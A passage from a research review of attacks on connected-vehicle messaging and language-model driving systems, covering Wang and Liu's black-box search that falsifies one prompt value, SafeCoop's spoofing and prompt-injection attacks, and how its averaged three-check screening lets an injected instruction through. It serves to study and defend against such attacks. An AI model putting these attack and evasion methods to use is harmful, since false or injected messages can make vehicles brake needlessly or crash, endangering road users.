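When a false message has a valid signature, the receiver has to examine its content. The European project SECREDAS demonstrated this kind of misbehaviour detection at a junction in Helmond, in the Netherlands, using test vehicles, a roadside camera and working traffic lights. In one scenario, an attacker makes the junction broadcast that every light is green.

The detector compares the intersection map message with the signal-timing message. The map shows where each lane leads, and therefore which movements cross. The signal-timing message gives the current phase of each movement. If two conflicting movements are green at once, the detector raises an alarm. The roadside unit then broadcasts a hazard warning and sends the traffic lights a request to switch to flashing. Van der Ploeg and colleagues admit that the lights may not switch, since they are under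 attack.

This rule is quick and requires no view of the junction, but it catches only messages that contradict themselves. If the attacker broadcasts green for the north–south road and red for the east–west road while the real lights show the opposite, no conflicting movements are green in the message, so it passes, as would a false countdown to the next change. The rule must also allow for the many junctions that properly give a green light to turning traffic that has to yield to oncoming cars, or it may raise false alarms.

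Detection also depends on a complete list of conflicting movements. A detector using openTLC's incomplete list would have accepted the same three dangerous pairs as the controller. An attacker in full control of the roadside unit could also falsify the map, or switch off a detector running on it.

Catching a self-consistent false message requires outside evidence. In another SECREDAS scenario, a hijacked car broadcasts that it is braking for a red light while it drives through. The roadside unit compares the car's messages with the camera's observations, detects the mismatch and warns nearby pedestrians through their phones. The researchers also developed a detector for three kinds of contradiction between messages and a vehicle's own sensors: two senders claim the same position, a sender reports a vehicle where the sensors find none, or the sensors find a vehicle that the sender leaves out.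 These comparisons work only within the sensors' view, so they would not help the car behind the lorry in the roadworks example.

The field tests were demonstrations in which a driver was always responsible for safety. Van der Ploeg and colleagues did not report detection rates or false alarms, so readers cannot tell from this work how often the rules would catch a real attacker.

After an alarm, other receivers will go on accepting a device's signatures until it is excluded or its private keys are deleted. A presentation published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes two ways to exclude a device that sends false messages. The authorities can put its certificates on a revocation list, or they can let the existing ones expire and refuse to issue more. In SECREDAS, a vehicle that detects an attack on itself can delete its own private keys. This is faster, but the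 attacked vehicle has to recognise the problem.

### Authentic messages that arrive too late

An attacker can also do harm by delaying genuine messages, without writing a false one or stealing a key. Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, studied an attacker who floods a roadside unit with useless traffic. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the roadside network but could not alter genuine messages or their timestamps. The flood kept the unit busy, so genuine messages arrived between 0.1 and about 2 seconds late.

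The researchers then tested the effect on driving. A real electric car on a 230-metre test lane followed a simulated car, whose messages reached it through a roadside unit. To make the trials repeatable, they did not flood the unit during each run but inserted delays based on those they had measured. They compared three versions of the software that controlled the following car:

1. With status sharing, the car in front sends only its current position, speed and acceleration. The follower estimates the rest of its path from these.

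2. With intention sharing, the car in front also sends its planned movement for the next 16 seconds, as 32 points half a second apart. It updates the plan 20 times a second.

3. The delay-aware version of intention sharing reads the timestamp, works out how old the plan is and skips the part that has already passed. If the plan runs out, the follower assumes that the car in front has stopped.

The researchers ran 13 attack scenarios with two vehicles and 13 with three. With status sharing, seven trials in each set ended in a collision with a simulated car, typically when the delay exceeded about one second. Neither form of intention sharing led to a collision. The error in matching the leading car's speed rose by up to 93% with status sharing, 5% with intention sharing and 1% with the delay-aware version. The delay-aware version was not always smoother, and in the worst case its acceleration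 and braking effort more than doubled compared with normal conditions.

This is good evidence that an old plan can be more useful than an old position, at least for one car following another in a straight line. Gupta and colleagues did not test lane changes, junctions or emergency manoeuvres that depart from the plan. Their controller was a conventional optimisation program rather than a language model, and the plans were lists of numbers taking up only 272 bytes.

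The method also assumes an honest leader. A dishonest leader could send a false plan, and a follower that trusted it would rely on up to 16 seconds of invented movement instead of a single false position. The results also show a drawback of freshness checks. A receiver that discards every message more than a second old protects itself against replayed recordings, but during a flood it also discards plans that could have prevented a collision.

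### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. A manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and show the approval authority how it has dealt with them. An annex lists countermeasures and the threats that the manufacturer must consider in its assessment.

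The listed threats include impersonation of a V2X sender, forged identities, replayed messages, and malicious V2X messages such as false CAMs and DENMs. To counter most of these, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. The countermeasure for forged identities is secure storage of cryptographic keys.

The annex also covers back-end servers, including fleet servers. The threats it lists include employees who abuse their access, intruders who get in over the internet or in person, and outages that affect how vehicles operate. Manufacturers must apply controls that minimise insider attacks and unauthorised access, and they need a way to recover where a service depends on the server.

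A false warning from a hijacked roadside unit is authentic and intact in the technical sense, so a vehicle can accept it and still satisfy the regulation's countermeasure for malicious V2X messages. The regulation also requires manufacturers to find another countermeasure if a listed one is not sufficient for a risk they have identified, to monitor for attacks, and to report on them at least once a year. A manufacturer whose cars acted on V2X messages would therefore have difficulty justifying signature checks alone. But the regulation does not prescribe any test of whether a signed message is true, and it applies to vehicle manufacturers, not to the road operators who run roadside units and signal controllers.

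## One falsified number in the prompt

A simple rule can catch a junction that broadcasts green in every direction, because the signals conflict. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, tested a much less conspicuous falsehood. They changed one number about one neighbouring vehicle, by at most 10%, in the prompt of a language model that predicts how a car will move, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

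### The prompt and the task

Wang and Liu rebuilt the predictor from *LC-LLM* (2024), a language model fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on written descriptions of traffic. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Their traffic data came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and they used 100,000 samples for training and 1,000 for testing.

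Each prompt starts with a fixed message that explains the task, the coordinates and the answer format. Next, a description of one scene gives the lane, speed, acceleration, type and size of the car whose motion the model has to predict, and its positions over the past two seconds. It then lists the nearest vehicles in up to eight directions, with their types, speeds and distances. In one printed example, a car 103 metres ahead in the lane to the left is travelling at 85.43 km/h.

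The model outputs a manoeuvre (keep lane, change left or change right) and four positions, one for each of the next four seconds. The correct answer is what the human driver did in the recording. A driving system could use such forecasts to anticipate other cars or to propose its own path, but the model did not drive anything in this experiment.

### How the search finds a harmful number

Wang and Liu assumed a black-box attacker, who can submit prompts and read the answers but cannot see inside the model. Their attacker uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a small group of candidates by trial and error. Each candidate specifies which value to change, such as the speed of the car in front, and by how much.

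The search starts with five random candidates. To make a new one, it halves the difference between two candidates, adds the result to a third, and mixes that with an existing candidate. The attacker puts the changed number in the prompt and runs the model. If the prediction is worse than it was with the existing candidate, the new candidate replaces it. After about ten rounds, or roughly fifty runs of the model, the attacker keeps the most harmful change.

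The attacker could alter only one value of one neighbouring vehicle, by at most 10% and within realistic physical bounds, so that the changes stayed plausible. The car in the example could therefore appear to travel at any speed from about 77 to 94 km/h. The data about the predicted car itself stayed intact.

A real attacker would face obstacles that this test leaves out. The search scores each candidate by comparing the prediction with the car's true path, which nobody knows in advance. An attacker could measure the change in the prediction instead, but would still need dozens of runs for a scene that lasts a few seconds. Wang and Liu acknowledge how much computing this takes and suggest that attackers might prepare tables of harmful changes or reuse changes that worked on a similar model.

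The researchers assume that the tampering could happen through V2X or other routes, such as sensor spoofing, but they edited the data directly and sent no messages. Altering a V2X message between sender and receiver, one of the routes they mention, would invalidate its signature. An authorised attacker could sign a false speed, but normally only for their own car, whereas the researchers' search could pick any neighbouring car and any value. A single dishonest car would therefore usually have less influence than the results suggest.

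The prompt also contains only a snapshot of each neighbour, so the model cannot compare a reported speed with that vehicle's earlier positions. A V2X receiver that gets several reports a second can make this comparison, a standard check in misbehaviour detection. Wang and Liu call the attack stealthy, but they did not test it against any detector.

### Effects on the forecasts

The attack made no difference to the average position error one second ahead, but four seconds ahead it raised the error from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, or by 29%. The sideways error grew by half, from 0.62 to 0.93 metres, while the error along the road rose only from 0.78 to 0.86 metres.

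Wang and Liu report an F1 score for the manoeuvres, which combines the share of predicted manoeuvres that were right with the share of real manoeuvres that the model found. The average score over the three manoeuvres fell from 92 to 81, or by 12%. Random changes within the same limits did almost no harm, so the damage depends on finding the right number.

The wrong manoeuvre predictions matter more than the extra 20 centimetres of error, which is small compared with the width of a motorway lane. Without the attack, the model recognised every case in which the driver stayed in lane. Under attack, it recognised only 76% and predicted a lane change in the rest. A car may brake needlessly if it wrongly predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will cut in. When Wang and Liu allowed changes of up to 30%, the model recognised only 38% of the lane-keeping cases.

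### Size, training and written reasoning

Wang and Liu repeated the attack on three variants of the model.

| Model | Position error after 4 s, normal | Position error after 4 s, attacked | F1, normal | F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, 7,000 training steps | 0.70 m | 0.90 m | 92 | 81 |
| 13B, 4,500 training steps | 0.71 m | 0.75 m | 90 | 84 |
| 7B | 0.88 m | 0.89 m | 87 | 80 |
| 13B with written reasoning | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 95 | 88 |

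The 7-billion-parameter model was less accurate under normal conditions, but its accuracy fell less under attack, so the two sizes were about equally accurate when attacked. Training the larger model for longer slightly improved its results under normal conditions and clearly worsened them under attack. Wang and Liu suggest that the longer-trained model relied too heavily on exact values. The training data may have encouraged this. The samples were balanced across the three manoeuvres, but highD contains only about 5,600 complete lane changes, so many samples must have been excerpts from the same lane changes.

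These comparisons are suggestive at best, because they involve one model of each kind and some of the differences are small enough to be partly due to chance. A small drop may also mean that the search missed a harmful number, since it made only about fifty tries per scene.

Wang and Liu trained the last variant to write down its reasoning before answering. It lists notable features, such as a high sideways speed or free space ahead on the left, and then a likely behaviour. It had the best F1 score both with and without the attack, but its relative drop was 7%, the same as for the model with shorter training. The type of error also changed. Under attack, the model still recognised every case of lane keeping but found only 70% of the real changes to the left, down from 91%. Missing a real lane change can be more dangerous than predicting one that doesn't happen.

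The search most often chose the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead, ahead on the left and ahead on the right, and the distances to the vehicles behind and ahead on the left. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the harm depended less on a few values. Wang and Liu infer from this that reasoning spreads the influence of any one number, and they recommend extra checks on the most vulnerable values. These values describe the car's closest neighbours, so its own sensors can often measure them. This makes it more practical to check them against V2X messages than to check a report of a hazard hidden behind a lorry.

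A later study casts doubt on whether reasoning protects driving models in general. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which take in camera images and text and produce written reasoning and a path. They scrambled words, changed capital letters and added character errors to the text, without changing its intended meaning. In simulations where the car followed the model's path, these changes pushed it significantly further off course in 72% of runs with the older model and 48% with the newer one.

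Changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. Sometimes the path shifted a lot while the reasoning hardly changed. This weakens Wang and Liu's explanation for the gain they measured, but it does not contradict the gain itself, because the models and the attack were different. It also makes a sensible written explanation poor evidence of a safe path. A simple program that corrected spelling and formatting made the attacks much less successful, but it would not help against a false speed, which is already correctly written.

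Wang and Liu did not compare their model with conventional predictors, so their results do not show that language models are more fragile. Conventional predictors have similar weaknesses. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a black-box attack on such predictors, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) examines a possible defence.

### From a wrong forecast to a collision

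Whether a wrong forecast causes a crash depends on how the car's software acts on it and how other traffic responds. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated both for conventional software. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. A fifth of them sent false V2X messages, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed to the messages they received.

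False reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. In 17 of the 105, at least one of the vehicles was acting on a false message at the time. In one case a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h, and the car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later.

A false message can also affect cars that never act on it directly. In another run, a false acceleration report caused a car to start moving. That car then truthfully reported its own movement, which prompted a second car to start moving too. A consistency check by the second car would have found nothing wrong with the first car's report. A test that ends with a prediction, like Wang and Liu's, cannot reveal these indirect effects.

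The figures are not estimates of real risk, because the researchers used a single traffic scenario with message security switched off. They also switched off the simulator's safe-speed check for cars acting on messages. Several other kinds of attack ended with slightly fewer collisions than the run without an attack, so only large differences mean much. Some of the false values were also off by far more than 10%.

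### Hudson and the closed prompt

Before Wang and Liu's work, Song, Ozmen and colleagues had asked whether a language model could notice false data in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024). They first tested four driving agents that read a text description of the scene. The attacks made objects appear, disappear, change type or shift position in the car's perception, and succeeded in 63% of cases. When an attack changed a stop sign into a 100 km/h sign, one agent decided to accelerate, and another remarked on the change but did not brake.

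Their own agent, Hudson, collects the results of the car's perception software over several moments and puts them into a fixed text template. Its standing instructions tell the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency:

- **Contextual:** an object does not fit its surroundings, such as a stop sign on a motorway.
- **Spatial:** an object's movement does not match its speed or direction.
- **Temporal:** an object suddenly vanishes or changes type.

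The model then chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, such as slowing down or changing lane, and explains its choice.

Hudson with GPT-4 detected 83% of 3,300 simulated attacks and chose a safe manoeuvre in 86%. Without the special instructions, GPT-4 chose safely in only 15% of a smaller set of attacks and never reported an inconsistency. Two small open models, Llama 3 and Gemma, chose safely in 74% and 80% of attacks. In 100 honest scenes, GPT-4 raised seven false alarms but always chose a safe manoeuvre.

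When an attacker added a false stop sign, GPT-4 noticed something odd in 90% of cases but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13%. It took an average of 11.8 seconds to answer, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 330 metres. Current models may be faster and more accurate, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Two of Hudson's assumptions matter for V2X. The first is that the car receives several moments of genuine data before the attack begins. In the tests, four such moments preceded three with false data, and GPT-4 did worse when there were fewer genuine ones. When a V2X warning concerns something out of sight, there may be no earlier genuine data to contradict it. The second assumption is that the attack produces glaring contradictions. Song and colleagues did not test Hudson's checks on changes as small as Wang and Liu's.

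The second assumption is that outsiders cannot write into the prompt. Song and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could change the values in Hudson's template but could not add sentences, which rules out prompt injection. This holds if the template accepts only numbers and fixed labels, but not if the software copies a sender's text into the prompt, as it could with a roadside advisory or as LangCoop does with other cars' descriptions. The sender can then write instructions for the model that is supposed to detect the attack, which might cause it to ignore an inconsistency. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) lists prompt injection among the main threats to models that handle V2X information.

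### Whether errors of meaning leave a numerical trace

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, argue that language models need a new kind of attack detection. Their four-page commentary contains no experiments. Conventional detectors look for residuals, the differences between sensor measurements and the values predicted by a mathematical model of the vehicle. A false measurement can produce a large residual. By contrast, they argue, a coherent but misleading description sent over V2X may cause a language model to misjudge what is happening, for instance by predicting the wrong manoeuvre, without any immediate anomaly in the numbers.

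The argument is plausible within its limits. A wrong forecast that a car will change lanes can still be physically possible. For the same reason, Eslami and Yu expect their deterministic safety check to pass needless manoeuvres that are safe and legal.

Conventional neural networks can also make this kind of error. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) presents one that predicts lane changes, tested partly on highD. Even with no attacker involved, it sometimes mistook a slight drift for the start of a lane change, and the paths it predicted in those cases were still generally smooth and physically plausible.

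Purely numerical attacks can also escape detection. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack on a simulated lane-keeping system in which false measurements steered a car out of its lane while seven conventional monitors raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that an existing detector caught only 4.6% of false position shifts smaller than half a metre, although a detector designed for such attacks remained reliable. How well an attack evades detection depends on the detector as well as on whether the false information is in words or numbers.

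Yang and colleagues' first proposed defence would translate a predicted lane change into numbers, such as the expected sideways speed and the time until the car reaches the lane marking, and compare these with a physical model. This also narrows their claim, since an error of meaning would then leave a numerical trace. The check might catch some of the false lane changes in Wang and Liu's experiment, because the attack did not alter the predicted car's own speed and past positions. It would be weakest just before a real lane change, when the car has barely begun to move sideways and a forecast is most useful.

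They also suggest monitoring the model's internal activity for unusual patterns and comparing its predictions with those of neighbouring vehicles. The comparison would fail if those vehicles had received the same false message. As a fallback, they recommend running a conventional predictor in parallel and leaving control of the car to software that engineers can verify.

Their warning that larger models are not necessarily more robust fits Wang and Liu's results, though one pair of old models is weak evidence. Their claim that a gradual attack could make the model's parameters drift is less convincing. Reading a prompt does not change them, so this would require a system that keeps training on the data it receives.

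The commentary's best-supported claim is that the prompt is a new point of entry for attacks, since conventional predictors cannot take a sender's sentences as input.

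## False messages among four simulated cars, and the SafeCoop defence

Wang and Liu changed single numbers in a prompt and measured only the forecast. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) falsified whole messages written in words and sent them to language models that were driving. They then measured how much of the damage other language models could prevent by screening the messages first.

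The cars come from LangCoop, an earlier system by Gao and colleagues in which cars exchanged written descriptions. The two research teams overlap. Each of the 32 scenarios in the CARLA simulator puts four of these cars among other simulated traffic and pedestrians. GPT-4.1-mini drives the cars and writes the false messages, while the larger GPT-4.1 screens the messages. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

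The messages combine free text and numbers, as in LangCoop. In slightly simplified notation, car *j* chooses its action as

*a*<sub>j</sub> = *D*<sub>j</sub>(*o*<sub>j</sub>, *l*<sub>j</sub>, *T*(Φ(*l*<sub>i</sub>)), other messages).

*D*<sub>j</sub> is the driving model, *o*<sub>j</sub> is what the car observes, *l*<sub>j</sub> is its own description, and *l*<sub>i</sub> is the message from car *i*. The function *T* translates that message to the receiver's viewpoint. Φ is the attacker's change, and the attacker wants the one that makes the car drive worst. Wang and Liu's attacker searched for the most harmful change, but the SafeCoop attacks follow prepared recipes, so a more determined attacker might do more damage.

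In SafeCoop, each violation multiplies the driving score by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running out of time. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 48.

### Lost, late, false and forged messages

Gao and colleagues tested four kinds of attack:

1. In connection disruption, the attacker cannot read or change messages but can stop them from arriving, for example by jamming the radio. The simulation deletes parts of messages at random or cuts off a pair of cars completely.

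2. In relay and replay attacks, the content is genuine but old. A relay attack substitutes an earlier message for the current one. A replay attack delivers the earlier message alongside the current one.

3. In content spoofing, the attacker rewrites the message. Some changes invent an emergency, remove objects or shift them by about 58 metres, and others add small random errors to the sender's position or speed. Another group puts an instruction in front of the sender's stated intention, such as a direction to disregard a traffic rule, a vague command or a false official-sounding alert. A last group adds a remark about the driver's age, sex or race, to test whether stereotypes affect the model.

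4. In multi-connection forgery, usually called a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several cars. Gao and colleagues used forged identities only to reinforce another attack, and the main results combine them with content spoofing.

Content spoofing therefore mixes false information with prompt injection. The results combine both in one driving score, so they cannot show whether invented hazards or injected instructions did more harm.

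The simulation also leaves out signatures. On a real V2X network, most of these changes would have to come from an authorised attacker.

### Believing false messages and ignoring all messages

| Messages | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperation | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| None | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 |
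| Lost | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Delayed or replayed | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Falsified | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Falsified, with forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Delayed or replayed, with defence | 46.26 | 57.27% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Falsified, with defence | 51.27 | 62.53% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Falsified, with forged identities and defence | 52.62 | 65.27% | 0.41 | 0.65 |

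Cars that believed falsified messages scored 30.31, below the 34.72 they scored with no messages. That gap could be partly chance, because it is only 4.4 points and the results are single averages without error margins. There is much stronger evidence that false content eliminated the entire 21-point benefit of cooperation.

Cars that received false content scored lower than cars that drove without messages because they completed only 43% of their routes, compared with 56%. They probably stopped for emergencies that did not exist, although the published scores don't separate the causes. Per kilometre, they hit fewer pedestrians and vehicles than the cars without messages. A needless stop mostly just lowers the score in the simulator, but it could cause a rear-end collision on a busy motorway.

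Cars affected by lost messages had the highest collision rates in the table, even higher than cars that received nothing. Fragments of messages may have misled them, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since a car that is completely cut off is in the same position as one driving alone.

Even when they exchanged only honest messages, these cars drove unsafely, hitting a pedestrian about every 2.7 kilometres. The experiment can therefore show how messages change a weak driver's behaviour, but not how often an attack would make a competent driver crash.

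### Old messages

Delayed and replayed messages lowered the driving score to 42.30, still 7.6 points above driving without messages. The replay attack left the current message in place, and much of what a message describes, such as the weather, the road layout or a parked car, stays true for several seconds. In Gupta and colleagues' trials with status sharing, however, delays of more than about a second led to collisions. The controller in those trials depended on messages to keep its distance, whereas a LangCoop car also has its own camera.

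A newer experiment separates two effects of bad timing. In *LANTERN*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SimLingo, a model that drives from camera images and text, to respond to one-sentence warnings about hazards not yet visible in the images, such as a pedestrian hidden by a large vehicle at the roadside. They ran the same 120 hazard routes with and without warnings and scored the driving from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and timing.

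| Warning | Score | Runs with a collision | Runs blocked or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 41.7% | 19.2% |
| On time | 75.5 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Too late to react early | 54.9 | 14.9% | 7.6% |
| Left in the prompt 10 seconds too long | 63.3 | 0% | 29.7% |

Late warnings were better than none, which agrees with SafeCoop. Warnings that continued after the hazard had gone caused no collisions but often kept the car from finishing. This makes it more plausible that SafeCoop's cars lost distance because they reacted to nonexistent dangers.

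Liu and colleagues did not test a warning about a nonexistent hazard. Their control routes contain neither the hazard nor the warning. A model trained only on true warnings learns to respond to warnings, but that training does not teach it to reject false ones.

On a signed V2X network, conventional software can stop many replayed messages before they reach a language model. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes timestamps and sequence numbers as the main defence and says the check must finish before the message reaches the driver-assistance software. In SafeCoop's appendix, Gao and colleagues also recommend both measures, but the defence they tested relies on language models to detect outdated information.

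However, timestamps do not reveal old content if an authorised attacker copies it into a new message and signs it. The signature and timestamp are valid, and only the description of the road is old. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) covers four types of Sybil attack, including a related one in which a malicious car records genuine messages and resends them later under forged identities.

### Why forged identities weakened the attack

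In SafeCoop, the driving score was higher when forged cars accompanied falsified content than when the content was falsified alone, even though a false report should be more convincing when several cars seem to confirm it. Falsified content alone reduced the score to 30.31, but the score was 35.13 with three forged cars, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts helped the model think. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, or small piece of text, and can use the results when processing later tokens. Extra text may therefore allow more computation, even if the text is useless.

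They tested this idea by replacing the other cars' messages with rows of dots. The driving score rose from 34.72 to 35.24 with 1,024 characters and to 40.02 with 4,096. The first increase is negligible, but the second is about as large as the effect they wanted to explain.

Other research confirms that meaningless text can help some models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 gained nothing from it, but that Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They could also read intermediate results from the model's internal state at the dots. Transplanting this state from one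 problem to another often changed the answer, which shows that the model was using those positions.

The same research gives reasons to doubt the explanation for SafeCoop. Brauer and colleagues saw an improvement only when the filler came between the question and the answer. In a driving prompt, received messages may well come before the final request for a manoeuvre. LangCoop's cars also write descriptions of the scene before they act, which already gives them extra computation.

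The type of filler also affects accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a large Qwen model got about 91% of multiplication problems right without filler. A number sequence raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of ordinary words, such as animals or colours, cut it almost to zero. Forged messages also consist of words, and those words bear on the task.

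A simpler explanation is that invented cars may contradict one another, and a model that detects this may rely more on its own camera. Another is that chance could account for much of a five-point difference. The test with dots cannot rule out either explanation, because it contained no false messages.

The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that forged identities are harmless. Gao and colleagues describe a more worrying attack, in which several invented cars repeat a message from five seconds earlier to fake a sudden traffic jam, but they report no results for it.

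They also assumed that the attacker already had the forged identities. On a network that requires signed messages, each invented car needs a valid certificate. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* says that an attacker can clone real credentials or use revoked ones before news of the revocation reaches every vehicle, and argues that receivers should therefore examine the radio signal as well as the certificate. This could work because all the invented cars' messages come from the same radio chip, as *Sybil-TraceGuard* explains. SafeCoop's checks rely only on the content of the messages and the receiver's own observations, so they cannot use this evidence.

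### The three checks

SafeCoop's defence screens each sender before the driving model sees the message. It uses three checks, all run with GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, and each check rates the sender from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues call this rating a trust score, but a higher number means the sender is more suspect, so "suspicion score" is a clearer name.

The semantic firewall checks for text that is dangerous in itself. The model first receives the names of the message's fields and selects those that could contain harmful information or malicious intent. It then reads and rates each selected field, so the firewall does not check the others. Gao and colleagues use the highest rating as the firewall's score so that one dangerous field is enough to flag a message.

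The consistency check compares the message with the receiver's front-camera image. The instructions tell the model to look for missing, invented or wrongly described objects, but only in the area that both cars can see. Otherwise the check would penalise honest cars for reporting objects hidden from the receiver, which is what makes cooperation useful. The limit also means that the check cannot detect a hazard that an attacker invents behind a lorry. The score is again the highest rating given to any field.

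The consensus check averages three ratings, which compare the sender's report with those of the majority of cars, with the receiver's own description, and with what the same sender reported a moment earlier. Gao and colleagues added the comparison with the receiver because forged identities can create a false majority. If one of the four cars invents three more, the attacker sends four of the seven reports.

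Each check has a time limit. If time runs out, the check switches to a shorter procedure and returns a cautious score based on what it has completed.

All three checks put the sender's text into the screening model's prompt, so an attacker could aim an injection at that model instead of the driving model. The comparison with the majority puts all the messages into one prompt, so an injection there might also affect the ratings of honest cars. The attacks in SafeCoop target the driving model and do not test this.

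### Translating "on my left"

The consistency check also needs to know where the sender means. An object on one driver's left may be on another driver's right, and a phrase cannot go straight into the equations that convert coordinates. SafeCoop solves this in three steps:

1. A language model turns the phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence between 0 and 1. For a vague word it has to guess. "Nearby", for instance, might become 5 metres with a confidence of 0.3.

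2. Ordinary software converts the position to the receiver's viewpoint. If the object is *x* metres ahead of the sender and *y* metres to its left, the receiver calculates

   *x′* = *x* cos *ψ* − *y* sin *ψ* + *t*<sub>x</sub>

   *y′* = *x* sin *ψ* + *y* cos *ψ* + *t*<sub>y</sub>

   where *ψ* is the difference between the cars' headings, and *t*<sub>x</sub> and *t*<sub>y</sub> give the sender's position relative to the receiver.

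3. A language model turns the result back into a sentence and uses vague words again where the confidence is low.

Suppose an oncoming car 20 metres ahead reports a pedestrian 5 metres to its right. Then *x* = 0, *y* = −5, *ψ* = 180° and *t*<sub>x</sub> = 20, which gives *x′* = 20 and *y′* = 5. For the receiver, the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left.

The calculation is exact, but it uses the position and heading that the sender reports. If the heading is wrong by 10 degrees, the calculated position of an object 50 metres from the sender shifts sideways by almost 9 metres, more than two lane widths. A false heading can make an accurate description look false. An attacker could also choose a heading that places a described object outside the camera's view, where the consistency check no longer applies.

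### How a strong alarm disappears in the average

SafeCoop gives the three checks equal weight and rejects a sender if the average exceeds 2.5:

*s* = (*s*<sub>firewall</sub> + *s*<sub>consistency</sub> + *s*<sub>consensus</sub>) / 3 > 2.5

The three scores must therefore add up to more than 7.5. The following invented examples show what this means in practice.

| Message | Firewall | Consistency | Consensus | Average | Decision |
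|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description with a dangerous instruction added | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | Accept |
| Mild doubts in all three checks | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | Reject |
| Blatant contradiction of the sender's own last message | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.44 | Accept |

In the top row, the firewall gives its strongest alarm, but the message still reaches the driving model. Gao and colleagues intended one dangerous field to be enough for a firewall score of 5, but averaging that score with those from the other two checks cancels its effect. This matters most for prompt injection, because an attacker can add an instruction to an entirely true description, which leaves the other two checks little to flag.

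The bottom row may help explain why old messages are hard to detect. A sudden jump back in time should show up most clearly when a message is compared with the sender's previous one, but that comparison makes up only a third of the consensus score and a ninth of the total. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the models' poor reasoning about time. Both causes could contribute.

Rejecting messages on a firewall score of 5 alone would close the first gap. It might also block more honest messages, particularly urgent ones that tell other cars to brake or change lane.

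### What the defence recovered

With the defence, the driving score under falsified content rose from 30.31 to 51.27. This is the 69% improvement reported in the paper's abstract, and it recovers about four-fifths of the score lost to the attack. The result was similar for forged identities, but for delayed and replayed messages the defence recovered less than a third of the loss. Gao and colleagues report no driving score with the defence for lost messages, because there is nothing to filter when a message fails to arrive.

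The defence must have let many useful messages through, because if it had rejected every message, the cars would have scored about 34.72, as they did without messages.

When the attack included forged identities, the defended cars took longer in the simulator, 108 seconds instead of 89. Gao and colleagues suspect they drove more cautiously. But they also completed about a third more of their routes, which could explain the whole increase.

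The researchers added the checks one at a time to find out what each contributed. The F1 score here measures how accurately the defence identified the malicious senders.

| Checks in use | Delayed or replayed: driving score | Delayed or replayed: F1 | Falsified and forged: driving score | Falsified and forged: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.30 | – | 35.13 | – |
| Firewall | 41.00 | 14.72% | 49.29 | 55.24% |
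| Firewall and consistency | 45.19 | 28.61% | 51.78 | 62.13% |
| All three | 46.26 | 33.43% | 52.62 | 67.32% |

Against falsified content, the firewall alone achieved about 80% of the full improvement. Most of the false messages must therefore have looked suspicious from their text alone, without any comparison with the road. This helps against blatant attacks, but a plausible false message would contain much less for the firewall to detect. For example, a message that misstates a neighbouring car's speed by 10%, the kind of change that Wang and Liu tested, contains no suspicious wording.

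The firewall did not help against old messages, because they were harmless when the sender wrote them. The consistency check produced most of the gain.

Adding more checks did not reduce every kind of collision. With forged identities, the cars hit 0.43 vehicles per kilometre using the firewall alone and 0.65 using all three checks. Gao and colleagues write that the full defence gave the lowest collision rates, but this is wrong for this case.

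### Reading the detection scores

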